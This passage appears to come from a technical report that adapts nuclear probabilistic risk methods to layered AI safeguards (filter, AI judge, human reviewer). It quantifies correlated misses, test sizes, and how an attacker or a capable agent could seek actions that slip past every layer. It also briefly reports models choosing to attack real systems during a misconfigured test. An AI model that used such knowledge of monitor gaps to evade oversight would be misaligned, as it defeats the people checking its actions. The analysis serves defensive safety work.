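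A small test of systems that check written reasoning had a similar result. In *Theoria* (2026), at least one of three checkers made an error on 15 problems, but all three made errors on only two of those. One checker examined each solution step by step, while the other two judged it as a whole.

Judges can also differ in what they read. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) considers three judges that read the same invoice e-mail before approving a payment. A forged e-mail can fool all three, but if each judge relies on a different document, it fools only the one that reads it. According to the paper, a planted note has the opposite effect, so dividing up the evidence doesn't help against every kind of deception.

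A low correlation between two judges' errors needs to be checked against the highest value their error rates allow. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average φ between a leading judge and a smaller open model was 0.07. The leading judges were wrong on roughly one item in ten and the open ones on about one in three, so φ could not have come near 1 for such a pair. The overlap was still small compared with its maximum, and adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, Hossain and colleagues found that more independent evidence did not guarantee better decisions. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges alone.

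### How a company could measure its own layers

The two safeguard studies suggest a procedure that the example company could follow:

1. Decide what counts as a catch. If any layer can escalate an action, calculate the results both ways. Have people check a sample of the labels, because automated graders are inconsistent. The one that Alotaibi and Ahmed used changed its verdict on 4.7 percent of repeated checks of the same text.
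2. Give every layer the same harmful actions, including kinds that nobody used to tune it. Where the harm depends on how a model responds, run the cases without safeguards too.
3. Record the result for each action and layer, with the exact model version. During Yang's test, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5 with an older version, usually without any other sign of the change.
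4. Count the actions that get past each pair of layers, each group of three, and the whole stack. Report an interval with every count.
5. Compare the overlap among actions of similar difficulty. If the test involves a search for successful attacks, repeat the search several times to see how much agreement it produces by itself.
6. Test the assembled system in the order in which it will run, and include harmless actions to see how many it blocks.

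Comparing the layers on actions of similar difficulty helps a company decide what to fix, but it doesn't change the risk. If two layers miss the same 5 percent of harmful actions, those actions get past both, whether the layers share a model or the actions are just hard to recognise. If the correlation disappears among actions of similar difficulty, the company should look for a layer that misses different actions. If it remains, the company has more reason to look for a shared cause, such as a misleading summary.

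The result of this comparison depends on how the analyst measures difficulty. Yang rated each action by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty accounted for between 31.8 and 61.8 percent of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers were included and how escalations were counted, so a company should treat its own percentage as a rough guide.

### How many test cases it takes

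Measuring how often all the layers miss the same action requires a large test when such misses are rare. If none of n harmful actions gets past all the layers, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. In one of Yang's collections, none of 129 actions got past both the rule layer and a judge. That result is compatible with a joint miss rate of up to about 2.3 percent, so it is weak evidence about whether the two fail independently.

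Estimating a rate takes more cases than putting a limit on it. About 40 joint misses are enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third.

| Joint miss rate | Cases needed to show the true rate is lower, if none gets through | Cases needed to see about 40 joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.0125% | 24,000 | 320,000 |

The last row's value, 1.25 × 10⁻⁴, is the probability of three wrong decisions in the company's tree if the errors are independent. These numbers apply when the cases are separate examples. If the company writes 30 harmful scenarios and has a model reword each one 100 times, the resulting 3,000 texts may provide closer to 30 cases' worth of evidence.

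Testing in stages can make the work manageable when the only aim is to count actions that get past every layer. The company could run 24,000 harmful actions through the filter, which would miss about 1,200 at its 5 percent miss rate, and send only those to the judge. If the judge's misses were independent of the filter's, about 60 would remain for human reviewers. Many more than that would already show dependence. The reviewers should see these actions mixed with ordinary ones, since people who know that every case is harmful will be unusually careful. Staged testing can't show how the reviewers would do on actions that the earlier layers caught, so it can't give φ for every pair of layers.

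Human review is the largest gap in the evidence so far. Neither Yang nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a person as one of the layers, so their results can't supply a value for a judge and a reviewer who both rely on the same model's summary. Suppose the company runs its own test and finds a φ of 0.2 between them. With miss rates of 5 percent each, the share of harmful actions that both miss is:

0.05 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.0475 = 0.012

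If the filter's misses are independent of the other two layers' misses, the probability of three wrong decisions is 0.05 × 0.012, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, almost five times the value in the tree. Together with the high dependence between release failures, this raises the total from 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ to about 9.4 × 10⁻⁴. With 100 harmful proposals a year, the company would expect one to get through about every 11 years instead of every 22. If the test was large enough to count the actions that all three layers missed, the engineer should use that count instead, because it doesn't assume that the filter's misses are independent.

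## Setting a minimum for joint human error

A joint probability can be very small even after an analyst has allowed for dependence. Suppose a crew could make six errors in a row, each with a probability of 0.01, and the analyst finds low dependence between each error and the next. THERP's formula gives 0.01 × 0.06⁵, or about 1 in 130 million. Many analysts don't believe any crew is that reliable. The models behind such figures rely on judgement and sparse data, and leave out events that could stop a whole crew from doing its job.

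Some analysts therefore set a minimum, or floor, for the joint probability of several human errors. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, the six errors would get a joint probability of 1 in 100,000.

### How a suggestion became a limit

The NRC's 2005 report on good practices suggests that the joint probability of the human errors in a cut set should not be below about 10⁻⁵ "unless otherwise justified", because analysts can hardly rule out causes they don't usually model, such as a heart attack. The report says it is not a standard.

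The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) examined the practice in *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010). According to EPRI, the NRC may have meant the number as a prompt to check for missed dependence, but many people read it as an absolute limit. Presley and colleagues say the same, though the two sources are not independent, because Gareth Parry led the EPRI study and co-wrote the later paper. But Parry had also reviewed the 2005 report while at the NRC, so was well placed to know what it meant.

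EPRI also surveyed six US utilities. Three set no floor for joint probabilities, and the others used floors between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, depending on the plant, the number of errors or the time available. Presley and colleagues add that neither 10⁻⁵ nor the relaxed value of 10⁻⁶ has a particular technical basis, though both are convenient because they match common decision thresholds.

EPRI and the NRC (2012) also address the floor in their joint guidelines on human error in fires, which readers have interpreted in opposite ways. In *Request for Additional Information* (Chawla, 2014), NRC staff told the operator of the Palisades plant in Michigan that they took the guidelines to mean a floor of 10⁻⁵, with a separate justification for each lower value, and asked for new risk results if the plant's fire model had not followed this. Six years later, the owner of the Clinton plant in Illinois cited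 the same part of the guidelines as evidence that 10⁻⁵ is only a suggestion and can distort results.

### Why analysts want a floor

Without a minimum, a combination that the search found can still drop out of the final list because its value is too low, and a reviewer who reads only that list can't question the value. Presley and colleagues point out that methods for judging dependence vary in quality, so a reviewer may have little reason to trust a very low value.

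The other argument is about causes that nobody has modelled. A PRA normally assumes that procedures are correct, that operators trust and follow them, and that training simulators behave much like the plant. It also treats equipment failures as complete, so it may include a valve that sticks open but not one that stops halfway. The organisational faults behind many real events can make several of these assumptions false at once.

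EPRI describes a floor as a placeholder for causes that analysts have not thought of. MERMOS, a French method, includes a similar allowance for individual human failure events. Its analysts add up the probabilities of all the ways they can identify that an action could fail, then add a residual of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for the ways they have not identified.

### What a floor does to the results

A floor can hide differences between accidents. If one combination of errors has a joint probability of 10⁻⁶ and another has 10⁻⁹, a floor of 10⁻⁵ raises both to 10⁻⁵. Presley and colleagues warn that an accident in which the crew has four or five chances to recover can then look as dangerous as one with two or three. Plants use risk rankings to decide what crews should practise, so this distortion could lead to worse training.

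The floor matters more at safer plants. EPRI expects that at certain European plants, which have an additional set of protected safety systems, floors would be among the largest contributors to the calculated risk. A plant's managers could do little with that result, because they can't fix an unknown cause. When NRC staff rated the seriousness of problems at plants, a floor of 10⁻⁵ also moved some very low-risk cases up to "white", the next category.

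Floors can also make the calculation much slower, even when the total barely changes. They apply only to human error, although the same organisational faults can disable equipment. Presley and colleagues note that PRAs generally don't model those links explicitly either, and rely on other safety measures to deal with them.

### Counting one cause twice

A floor can also count the same cause more than once. Presley and colleagues give an example with two cut sets that start from the same initial fault:

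- initial fault, error 1, error 2, error 3
- initial fault, error 1, error 2, error 4

Both combinations of errors have calculated joint probabilities below 10⁻⁵, so the analyst raises each to the floor. If F is the frequency of the initial fault, the total is:

F × 10⁻⁵ + F × 10⁻⁵ = F × 2 × 10⁻⁵

Suppose the floor represents a single cause, such as a crew member's heart attack, with a probability of 10⁻⁵. One heart attack would cause both combinations, so the correct total is F × 10⁻⁵. The software doubles this total because it treats the two floors as unrelated events.

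Two combinations after the same fault produce only a small error, but 100 would make the total 100 times too high. In practice, a floor covers an unknown mixture of causes, some of which could affect only one accident, so the correct total lies somewhere between counting the floor once and counting it for every combination.

EPRI offers a partial remedy for errors that defeat the same safety function. The analyst can use an OR gate to add the same event, under the same name, beneath each error. The software then counts that event once, like the shared release failure C in the AI company's tree.

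### Minimum values for different situations

EPRI proposed replacing the single number with values that depend on how strongly the errors are connected:

| Situation | Minimum joint probability |
|---|---|
| Independent: the errors affect different safety functions, at separate times, with a successful action in between | None |
| Very low dependence: the plant's condition shows that the first response failed, procedures are clear, a separate crew member monitors the need for the second response, and an alarm signals it | 10⁻⁶ |
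| Low dependence: the same, but without the alarm | 10⁻⁵ |
| Moderate or high dependence | None, because the analyst uses the calculated value |

An analyst may also argue in writing that a combination with very low dependence has a negligible probability.

These values are less arbitrary than a single minimum for every case, and they give credit for useful safeguards such as a separate monitor. But they are still expert judgements, and the study does not show that an alarm makes joint failure ten times less likely.

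### How a floor differs from a raised value

Floors and raised values both replace a low probability with a higher one, but they do different jobs:

| | Raised value | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | Each error separately | The joint probability of a combination |
| Typical size | 0.1 to 1.0 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Purpose | To find combinations before anyone judges their dependence | To limit how low the joint probability can go afterwards |
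| In the final result? | No, a realistic value replaces it | Yes, wherever the calculated value is lower |

The NRC's 2005 report contains two minimums for joint probabilities, which are easy to confuse. For early calculations, it recommends a probability of at least 0.1 for a single error and generally at least 0.05 for several errors occurring together. The 0.05 minimum is 5,000 times the suggested floor, but analysts should replace it with a detailed estimate for any combination of errors that matters.

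Exelon Generation's *Response to Request for Additional Information Regarding License Amendment Requests* (2020) describes the use of both kinds of value at Clinton. To search for combinations, the analysts raised each error probability to at least 0.1. In the final model, they set a minimum joint probability of 10⁻⁶, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ if the crew had more than 15 hours for at least one of the actions.

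Reviewers had found that this search could miss important combinations. Exelon Generation replied that a lower truncation limit would mainly add long combinations, such as those with seven or more errors, and that the floor would then exaggerate their risk. But seven errors at 0.1 each have a product of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the floor, so the search could drop a combination that the final model would have kept. To avoid this, each error would need a raised value of about 0.14.

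The NRC also asked for a justification of any floor below 10⁻⁶. Exelon Generation responded by testing how a floor of 10⁻⁵ would change the time the plant was permitted to keep running in ten cases, each with different equipment out of service. That time fell by less than 0.2 percent in eight cases and by about 5 percent in the other two, from 27.7 to 26.2 days.

This understates how much the choice of floor mattered. Fire accounted for most of the added risk in those two cases, and the analysts left the fire model unchanged in the test. The part of the added risk that they recalculated rose by 56 percent.

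### Using the floor as a test

Presley and colleagues recommend keeping the floor out of the main model and using it to test a particular decision. The analyst recalculates the risk with a floor applied to every combination the search found, including those that truncation later removed. If the result stays within the limits for the decision, the analyst records the test and stops.

If it doesn't, the analyst identifies the accidents responsible and describes how the crew would respond in each, including what would alert them and how the plant's procedures would keep one mistake from leading to another. Decision-makers can then accept the uncertainty or ask for extra protection. The authors accept that other approaches, including a floor in the main model, may be reasonable. The advantage of their own is that a number without a technical basis can be used to prompt an investigation but not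 to settle the decision.

### A floor for AI safeguards

The AI example shows why a company shouldn't adopt the nuclear floor of 10⁻⁵ without also investigating how its layers fail. In the original tree, which assumed independence, seven of the eight cut sets have probabilities below that floor. Raising each to the floor would increase the total from 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.95 × 10⁻⁴. The combination of three release failures would then tie with six others, so it wouldn't stand out. With high dependence, the joint probability of those three failures was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 times the floor.

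The same floor also allows more failures when there are more opportunities for them. If a reactor fault happens once in 100 years and the floor is 10⁻⁵, the crew's joint failure follows it once in 10 million years. If an AI provider received a million harmful requests a day, ten would succeed each day at the same probability. The original reason for the floor also applies less well to AI models, because their blind spots persist, whereas an event such as a heart attack affects one crew on one day.

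A company could instead add one event to its tree for an unlisted cause that defeats all three layers. EPRI's newer method has a comparable event for unanalysed dependence. Because the company's event would be a cut set by itself, the software would count it only once. It would also add the same amount of risk before and after most improvements, so it wouldn't distort a comparison of, say, a better judge and a safer release process. EPRI makes this point about the rupture of a reactor vessel, which PRAs often model as a single event leading directly to core damage.

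Tests and operating records could provide evidence for the event's probability. If no harmful action gets past the whole system in n representative tests, the company can't claim a rate below about 3/n. Unlike the nuclear floor, this limit falls as the company does more testing. But tests in a separate environment may never expose the live system's faults, so the company also needs its operating logs. If the logs show that all three layers were off together for one hour in a year, a joint probability below about 10⁻⁴ would be hard to defend.

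Without such evidence, the company could follow another EPRI suggestion and work out how high the value would have to be to change a decision. Suppose it will tolerate one successful harmful action every ten years. With 100 harmful proposals a year, the total probability that a harmful proposal succeeds can't exceed 0.001. The latest total for the example was 9.4 × 10⁻⁴, including the dependent releases and the overlap between judge and reviewer. That leaves 6 × 10⁻⁵ for unlisted causes, or about one harmful proposal in 17,000. To support that figure by testing, the company would need to run about 50,000 cases without any harmful proposal getting through for a reason missing from the tree.

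If it first separated its release processes, the known risk would fall to about 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. The allowance for unlisted causes would then be about six times as large, and 8,000 such cases would be enough.

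## Searching by cause instead of by raised numbers

A search with raised error probabilities produces a list of combinations, and analysts must then work out which of them share a cause. In 2021, EPRI began developing a method that starts with the cause instead. Analysts describe a cause that could make several operator actions fail, then add it to the fault tree as a separate event. EPRI published the final version in November 2025 under the name Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM), where "credible" means realistic.

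### EPRI's objections to the raised-value search

Thornsbury and colleagues, who present the method, object mainly to how much work the older search creates. Analysts start by assuming that all the errors in a cut set are fully dependent, and have to justify any lower level of dependence. They can't examine tens of thousands of combinations closely, so the results are often too pessimistic. Thornsbury and colleagues think the insights aren't worth the effort.

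The search also comes late in the work. Ulrich and colleagues explain that analysts can't see how their joint probabilities affect the total risk until they solve the model again. Refining one combination can change the importance of others, so the results usually take several rounds to settle.

Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues (2026) mention in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* that the calculated risk in some existing models goes down when analysts remove a system. Plants use these models to decide what they can safely take out of service, so this error could mislead them.

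### Grouping actions that could fail together

The analyst begins with the actions operators may have to take after an accident starts, and groups them by the safety function they serve, such as keeping enough water in the reactor, and by the support system they operate. Service water, for example, cools both safety systems and diesel generators, so mistakes in operating it can have very different consequences even though the crew follows the same procedures.

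For each group, the analyst writes a narrative of how a single failure could defeat every action in it. If no plausible narrative exists, the actions don't belong together. The analyst can also use a good narrative to identify what to fix, such as a confusing procedure or a gap in training.

The groups must be independent, because the software multiplies their probabilities whenever two of them occur in the same cut set. Analysts look for the usual signs of independence, such as a change of crew. If two narratives overlap, they move actions from one group to the other or merge the groups.

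Thornsbury and colleagues demonstrate this with the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps, which can leak if they lose their cooling. They sorted the operator actions in a plant model into 27 categories. One category clearly concerned the seals, 19 clearly didn't, and they checked the actions in the other seven individually. This gave them a group of seven actions, including starting a backup cooling pump and stopping the coolant pumps before the seals were damaged. The crew would have between 10 and 30 minutes for each action.

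One of the seven actions, starting a cooling tower fan, is only indirectly connected with the seals. The analysts included it because it was not more closely connected with any other action in the model. Another team could reasonably have left it out.

### Estimating the group's probability

CDFM offers two ways to estimate how often the shared failure happens. The simpler one uses the lowest cognitive error probability in the group, which is the probability of failing to notice, understand or decide, excluding slips in carrying out the action. This method suits groups whose values lie within about a factor of ten and were estimated in similar detail. The seal group's values span a much wider range, from 0.00014 to 0.027, a factor of almost 200.

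The analysts therefore made a new estimate, using the same method as for single errors. They considered eight ways a crew's thinking can go wrong, such as missing a signal or skipping a step, and asked whether any of them could make all seven actions fail. Several alarms and procedures would point the crew towards the right response, so the analysts judged all eight to be negligible or inapplicable.

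The remaining possibility was that the crew would concentrate on the wrong problem. Thornsbury and colleagues note that this happened during a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant, when the crew there neglected seal cooling. For such cases, CDFM recommends a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ if the crew has less than an hour to recover, and 5 × 10⁻⁵ if it has longer and can expect help. The seal group received the higher value.

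The two approaches give reasonably close results, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. But the second figure is a default that EPRI derived from its earlier guidance on floors, so it depends on expert judgement just as THERP's percentages do. The narrative clarifies what the number is meant to represent without making it more certain.

Gunter and colleagues compare the result with THERP, which gives joint probabilities from 0.000465 to 0.017 depending on which of the seven actions fail. The difference is greatest for the hardest actions. Two of these have error probabilities of 0.035 each, so both would fail by chance with a probability of about 0.0012. Adding the group's 0.0005 gives 0.0017, a tenth of THERP's 0.017. The example can't show whether THERP's estimate is too high or CDFM's is too low.

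### Adding the shared cause to the tree

The analyst places the group event under an OR gate with each action in the group. A second event, for dependence that nobody has analysed, goes under almost every action that follows the start of an accident, and serves as the model's floor. Let A and B be separate errors in two actions, D the group event and U the unanalysed dependence. Both actions fail if:

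(A OR D OR U) AND (B OR D OR U) = D OR U OR (A AND B)

D counts only once, however many actions are in the group, just as the shared release failure C does in the AI company's tree. This removes the need for seed values and for most of the recovery rules that correct cut sets afterwards.

The arrangement resembles the beta-factor model for equipment and has the same weakness. D defeats either the whole group or none of it, so a cause that defeats only three of the seven actions needs a separate event.

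### What the peer reviewers asked for

Industry reviewers examined CDFM in the spring of 2026 and recorded 11 findings, but no fundamental flaws. The most important finding was that the choice of groups, the newest part of the method, needed a better-documented technical basis. The reviewers also asked for more testing and guidance on external hazards such as earthquakes, where analysts may use multipliers to adjust error probabilities.

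EPRI's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, a register of new methods, lists the review as complete but its findings as still being closed. Gunter and colleagues nevertheless describe CDFM as ready for the industry to adopt. Two utilities are running pilots in 2026 and plan to have the results reviewed in 2027.

The reviewers' main concern matters because the method depends on choosing the right groups. Thornsbury and colleagues accept that analysts may miss some groups and have to repeat part of the work after seeing the results. EPRI's team has tried CDFM on one full plant model, a fire model and parts of two others, without convergence problems. Its published comparison with THERP covers the probabilities for one group and doesn't show whether CDFM finds the same important combinations as a raised-value search.

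### Including dependence before truncation

Ulrich and colleagues propose a less drastic change, in which analysts keep THERP's dependence levels but assign them from event trees while still building the model. In one of their examples, operators fail to start a cooling-water system and may then fail to start a backup water supply. The dependence between the two failures is normally high, but it drops to low in two accident sequences where the reactor has water at first, which gives the crew 200 minutes instead of 30.

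This would make the search for combinations unnecessary, but the software would still apply the levels after generating the cut sets. Truncation could therefore remove a combination before its probability had been corrected.

Kim, Han and Kim (2022), in *Direct fault-tree modeling of human failure event dependency in probabilistic safety assessment*, avoid this by writing the dependence into the tree itself. Suppose one safety function fails because of operator error A or equipment fault X, and another fails because of operator error B or equipment fault Y. With + for OR, and letters side by side for AND, both functions fail if:

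(A + X)(B + Y) = AB + AY + BX + XY

Only the first term contains both errors. If A makes B more likely, that term needs a higher probability for B, written here as B\*. Kim, Han and Kim replace B throughout the tree with:

ĀB + AB\*

Ā means that the crew did not make error A. The expression therefore gives B its ordinary probability if A hasn't happened and its higher probability if it has. Multiplying out gives:

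(A + X)(ĀB + AB\* + Y) = AB\* + AY + ĀBX + XY

Two other terms disappear, AĀB because it is impossible and AB\*X because AB\* is already enough. Since crews usually succeed, the software treats Ā as certain and shortens ĀBX to BX. This leaves the original four cut sets, with the dependent probability already in the right one.

In their example, two safety functions can each fail through an equipment fault or an operator error with a probability of 0.01. The cut set containing both operator errors has a frequency of 10⁻⁷ if the errors are independent and 10⁻⁶ if the first raises the probability of the second to 0.1. With a truncation limit of 10⁻⁶, the usual procedure drops this cut set before correcting it, while the new tree keeps it. Keeping it raises the total by about 8 percent, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

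The substitution works properly only if each error would defeat its safety function by itself. If the first action only backs up an automatic signal, the tree can produce meaningless cut sets that someone has to remove. A pair of errors must also have the same level of dependence throughout the tree, which rules out exceptions like the one for the backup water supply. The tree grows quickly because n errors require 2ⁿ − 1 events. Four errors need 15, the most that the researchers' software can generate, and ten would need 1,023.

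The AI company's release failures meet these conditions, since there are only three and each one disables its layer. If the engineer writes high dependence into the tree, the software would keep all eight cut sets at a limit of 10⁻⁶ without raised or seed values. But the engineer must already know that the three failures are connected, because this method only protects known dependence from truncation and can't discover it.

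### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a probability for each effect under every combination of its causes. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) uses one to distinguish two kinds of dependence that THERP's levels combine. A crew's failure at one task may be evidence that the procedure is confusing, which makes an error in the next task more likely if that task uses the same procedure. The failure may also change the conditions for the next task, for instance by adding stress or using up time.

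The distinction would be useful for AI safeguards. If the judge misses an action, the action is probably hard to recognise, so the reviewer is more likely to miss it too. If the judge also tells the reviewer that the action is safe, its mistake makes the reviewer's job harder. Hiding the verdict would remove only the second problem.

The main difficulty is finding the probabilities. An error with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, and Hamza points out that many can come only from expert opinion. The demonstration by Cheng and colleagues is also very limited. It covers only a case in which the first task succeeds, which lowers the probability of the next error by about 2 percent. The true reduction is probably smaller, because they divide by 1 where Bayes' rule requires dividing by the prior probability of success, about 0.987.

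### One faulty release in the AI example

Cause-based methods could suit the AI company because layers as different as a filter, a judge and a reviewer can still fail from a shared cause. In *A General Cause Based Methodology*, O'Connor and Mosleh criticise the usual models of common-cause equipment failure for covering only identical components and ignoring a system's particular defences.

An engineer following EPRI's steps would look at what supports the layers and see that one release process serves all three. The release team has already supplied the narrative, a wrong setting in the shared configuration file. This is event C, which the original tree left out. Placing C under all three layers reveals the combination of R2, J2 and H2 immediately, without raised values.

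Using the lowest probability in the group would give C a value of 0.001. That would mean every release that disables the filter also disables the other two layers, although the engineer knows that each team makes some releases of its own. A fresh estimate is better. Suppose the logs show one such mistake a year, which takes two hours to discover:

2 hours / 8,760 hours ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁴

After subtracting this from R2, J2 and H2 to avoid counting it twice, the engineer gets a total of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. With 100 harmful proposals a year, one would get through about every 28 years. The estimate is easier to check than a THERP level because it depends on two things the company can measure. It also shows how much a fix would help. For example, a test action that revealed the mistake within five minutes would reduce C to about 10⁻⁵.

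High dependence between the release failures gave a higher total, 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. About three quarters of the difference comes from releases that disable two layers and leave the third working. C doesn't cover these releases, so the new tree still treats the two failures as independent.

The engineer would make a second group for the base model, which runs the judge and writes the reviewer's summaries. The two groups may not be independent, because a faulty release could install a bad version of that model. The engineer would have to assign this case to only one group.

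Searching by cause depends on someone recognising that the release process is shared. The three teams that described the original layers missed this, but the raised-value search put their release failures at the top of its list without anyone suspecting a connection.

### Choosing a method and checking it with the other

The two searches tend to miss different things:

| | Starting from causes | Raising error probabilities |
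|---|---|---|
| What the analyst needs first | Knowledge of what the layers share | A complete fault tree |
| What it can reveal | Failures that a team forgot to list | Combinations that nobody suspected |
| What it can miss | A shared cause that nobody thinks of | A failure that isn't in the tree |
| Work after a change | Review the groups affected | Repeat the search |

Starting from causes is better while a company is still designing its safeguards, or if it changes them every few weeks. A raised-value search is more useful once a full tree exists, especially if different teams wrote its parts. It would also make sense before a major launch, when missing a combination would be worse than spending a few days on analysis.

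Some nuclear methods already combine raised probabilities with an analysis of causes. Kichline and colleagues judge dependence by its causes, but only for pairs of errors that analysts have already found in cut sets. Hamza first sets every human error probability to 1 or close to it, to find the accidents in which operators matter most. He then restores the probability of the first error in each sequence to its ordinary value and leaves the others at 1, as if they were completely dependent. He drops any combination that still makes no significant difference and analyzes only the rest in detail with a Bayesian network, which keeps the number of probabilities manageable.

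In *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, Ahn, Heo and colleagues (2022) say that working from event trees and procedures finds combinations that cut sets alone miss. They applied their method to only one accident, a ruptured steam generator tube, and didn't compare the combinations it found with those from cut sets, so it is unclear how much each kind of search adds in practice.

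The AI company could use each search to check the other. The engineer would start from the release process, list everything it delivers, and check that the tree contains a matching failure for each layer. If the review team had forgotten H2, this check would catch the omission, which raising values in the tree could not reveal.

The engineer would then run the raised-value search on the tree that includes C and check whether a group event covers each combination near the top of the results. The combination of R1, J2 and H2 would appear with a value of 0.05, and no event in the tree would explain why the judge and the routing might fail together while the filter still worked. If the release team confirmed that one release could cause this, the engineer would add it as a separate event.

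## What changes when an attacker or the model seeks the gaps

All the figures for the AI company so far describe accidental failures. They give the chance that the filter has a gap, the judge misreads the action, and the reviewer makes a mistake on the same harmful proposal. An attacker can search for a proposal that gets past all three, and the agent itself might do the same if it is capable enough and determined to get the action through.

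### The objection

The usual argument against redundancy in security is that an attacker who can defeat one defence can easily defeat a copy of it. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) tests this argument on the internet's 13 root name servers, which hold the top level of its address directory. In principle, the service keeps running as long as any one server does.

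| Threat | What 13 servers add over one |
|---|---|
| Fires, floods and hardware faults at separate sites | Almost complete protection, because the faults are close to independent |
| Physical attacks on the premises | The attacker needs nearly 13 times the effort |
| A software defect that all the servers share | Very little |
| Damage to one server that subverts the whole set | Nothing, and each extra server is another way in |

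In the last row, the servers no longer back one another up, so an analyst would have to replace the AND gate in the fault tree with an OR gate. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that in the security version of the problem, the adversary is the common cause.

A critic of Dung and Mai went further in an online discussion, arguing that an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen together, so studying their correlation is irrelevant for powerful AI. On this view, AI safety should borrow from fields that face intelligent opponents, which reactor safety mostly does not. The critic conceded that the analysis might help with current systems.

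### How an opponent changes the numbers

Littlewood and Strigini work out the effect for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for break-ins. They sort attacks into types and add up the results:

P(both miss) = sum over all types of: share of attacks × (A's miss rate × B's miss rate + covariance within the type)

The miss rates depend on the detectors, but attackers control the shares. The two earlier pairs of safeguard layers show how much this can matter. In one pair, both layers miss 1 percent of the first half of harmful actions and 19 percent of the second. In the other pair, one layer is weak on the first half and the other is weak on the second.

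| Harmful actions sent | Both miss, same weak half | Both miss, opposite weak halves |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1.81% | 0.19% |
| First half only | 0.01% | 0.19% |
| Second half only | 3.61% | 0.19% |

An opponent who sends only hard actions against the first pair doubles their success rate. The correlation φ falls to 0 even though the risk rises, because in this example the layers' misses are independent within the hard half. Against the second pair, the opponent gains nothing by switching halves.

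In the second arrangement, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity", each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. Even if their failures aren't independent, two layers can't both miss a larger share of any type of threat than the better one misses alone. That limit is 1 percent for the second pair in either half, but 19 percent for the first pair in the hard half.

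The limit applies to the average action of a type. A particular action might still get past both layers every time, and an opponent needs to find only one such action. Dividing actions into finer types helps, but nobody can measure a miss rate for every possible action.

The critic is right that a correlation measured on an ordinary mix of actions is a poor guide to what an opponent can achieve. Shared weaknesses still matter because the opponent is looking for them, and a company that knows where its layers are all weak can add one that is strong there.

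An opponent also chooses how often to try. If 1,000 independent attempts each had the example's latest total chance of success, 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ per harmful proposal, the probability that at least one got through would be about 61 percent. After the first success, the same action may work repeatedly until somebody fixes the weakness. Littlewood and Strigini therefore separate the time to the first successful intrusion from what happens next. The example's estimate of one success every 11 years doesn't account for this difference, so the company shouldn't quote it as a measure of protection against an attacker.

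They still defend using probability because, although an attack is deliberate, the system's owner doesn't know when the next successful one will come, and the attacker doesn't know everything about the system. There may be data to extrapolate from for vandalism by large crowds, but there is almost none for a single attack by a hostile government. In that case, a probability can only express how strongly someone believes something, and its main use is to compare designs and let others challenge an expert's reasoning.

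### Joint failures with no opponent

Many joint failures happen without anyone arranging them. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents all resulted from the same misconfiguration in tests run by one outside partner. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic believes that none would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

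This is only partly a reply to the objection, because the models themselves chose to attack real systems once the connection was open.

A safeguard can also stay broken for a long time without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, mentions a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that lasted eleven months before the company discovered it. The gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons. It may not have affected all traffic. But if the example company's filter were completely off for eleven months, that one outage would equal the total downtime that the 0.001 assigned to R2 allows over more than 900 years.

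The raised-value search is good at finding accidents like these, and fixing them also takes opportunities away from an opponent. But timing matters more when there is an opponent. The estimate for the faulty release, C, assumed that harmful proposals arrive evenly through the year, so few fall within the two hours when all three layers are off. That assumption would fail if an opponent could tell when those hours were.

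### Keeping an event at 1.0

During the search, the analyst temporarily sets a failure's probability to 1.0, then restores a realistic value afterward. If an opponent can cause the failure at will, 1.0 can be realistic, and the analyst can keep it in the final result.

Suppose an attacker can reliably write actions that pass through a gap in the filter's rules (R1) and that the judge misjudges as safe (J1). With both at 1.0, the tree reduces to:

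Top event = H1 OR H2

Protection now rests on human review alone. The reviewer wrongly approves 5 percent of harmful actions, and the routing is off for another 0.2 percent, so about 0.052 get through. With 100 harmful proposals a year, that is five successes a year instead of one every 74 years. The same calculation works for other assumptions about what the opponent can do:

| Failures held at 1.0 | What still protects | Harmful actions that succeed |
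|---|---|---|
| None | Filter, judge and reviewer | 0.000135 |
| R1 | Judge and reviewer | 0.0026 |
| R1 and J1 | Reviewer | 0.052 |
| J1 and H1 | Filter | 0.051 |
| R1, J1 and H1 | Nothing | 1 |

As in the search, the right-hand column shows how much protection remains. How often harm occurs depends on whether such an opponent turns up.

Holding the probabilities of some events at 1.0 can reverse the company's priorities. In the calculation for accidents with highly dependent releases, separating the three release processes lowered the total by about 71 percent. With R1 and J1 at 1.0, separating the processes changes nothing, while halving the reviewer's error rate nearly halves the risk. The company has reason to do both, but would miss one if it made only one of the calculations.

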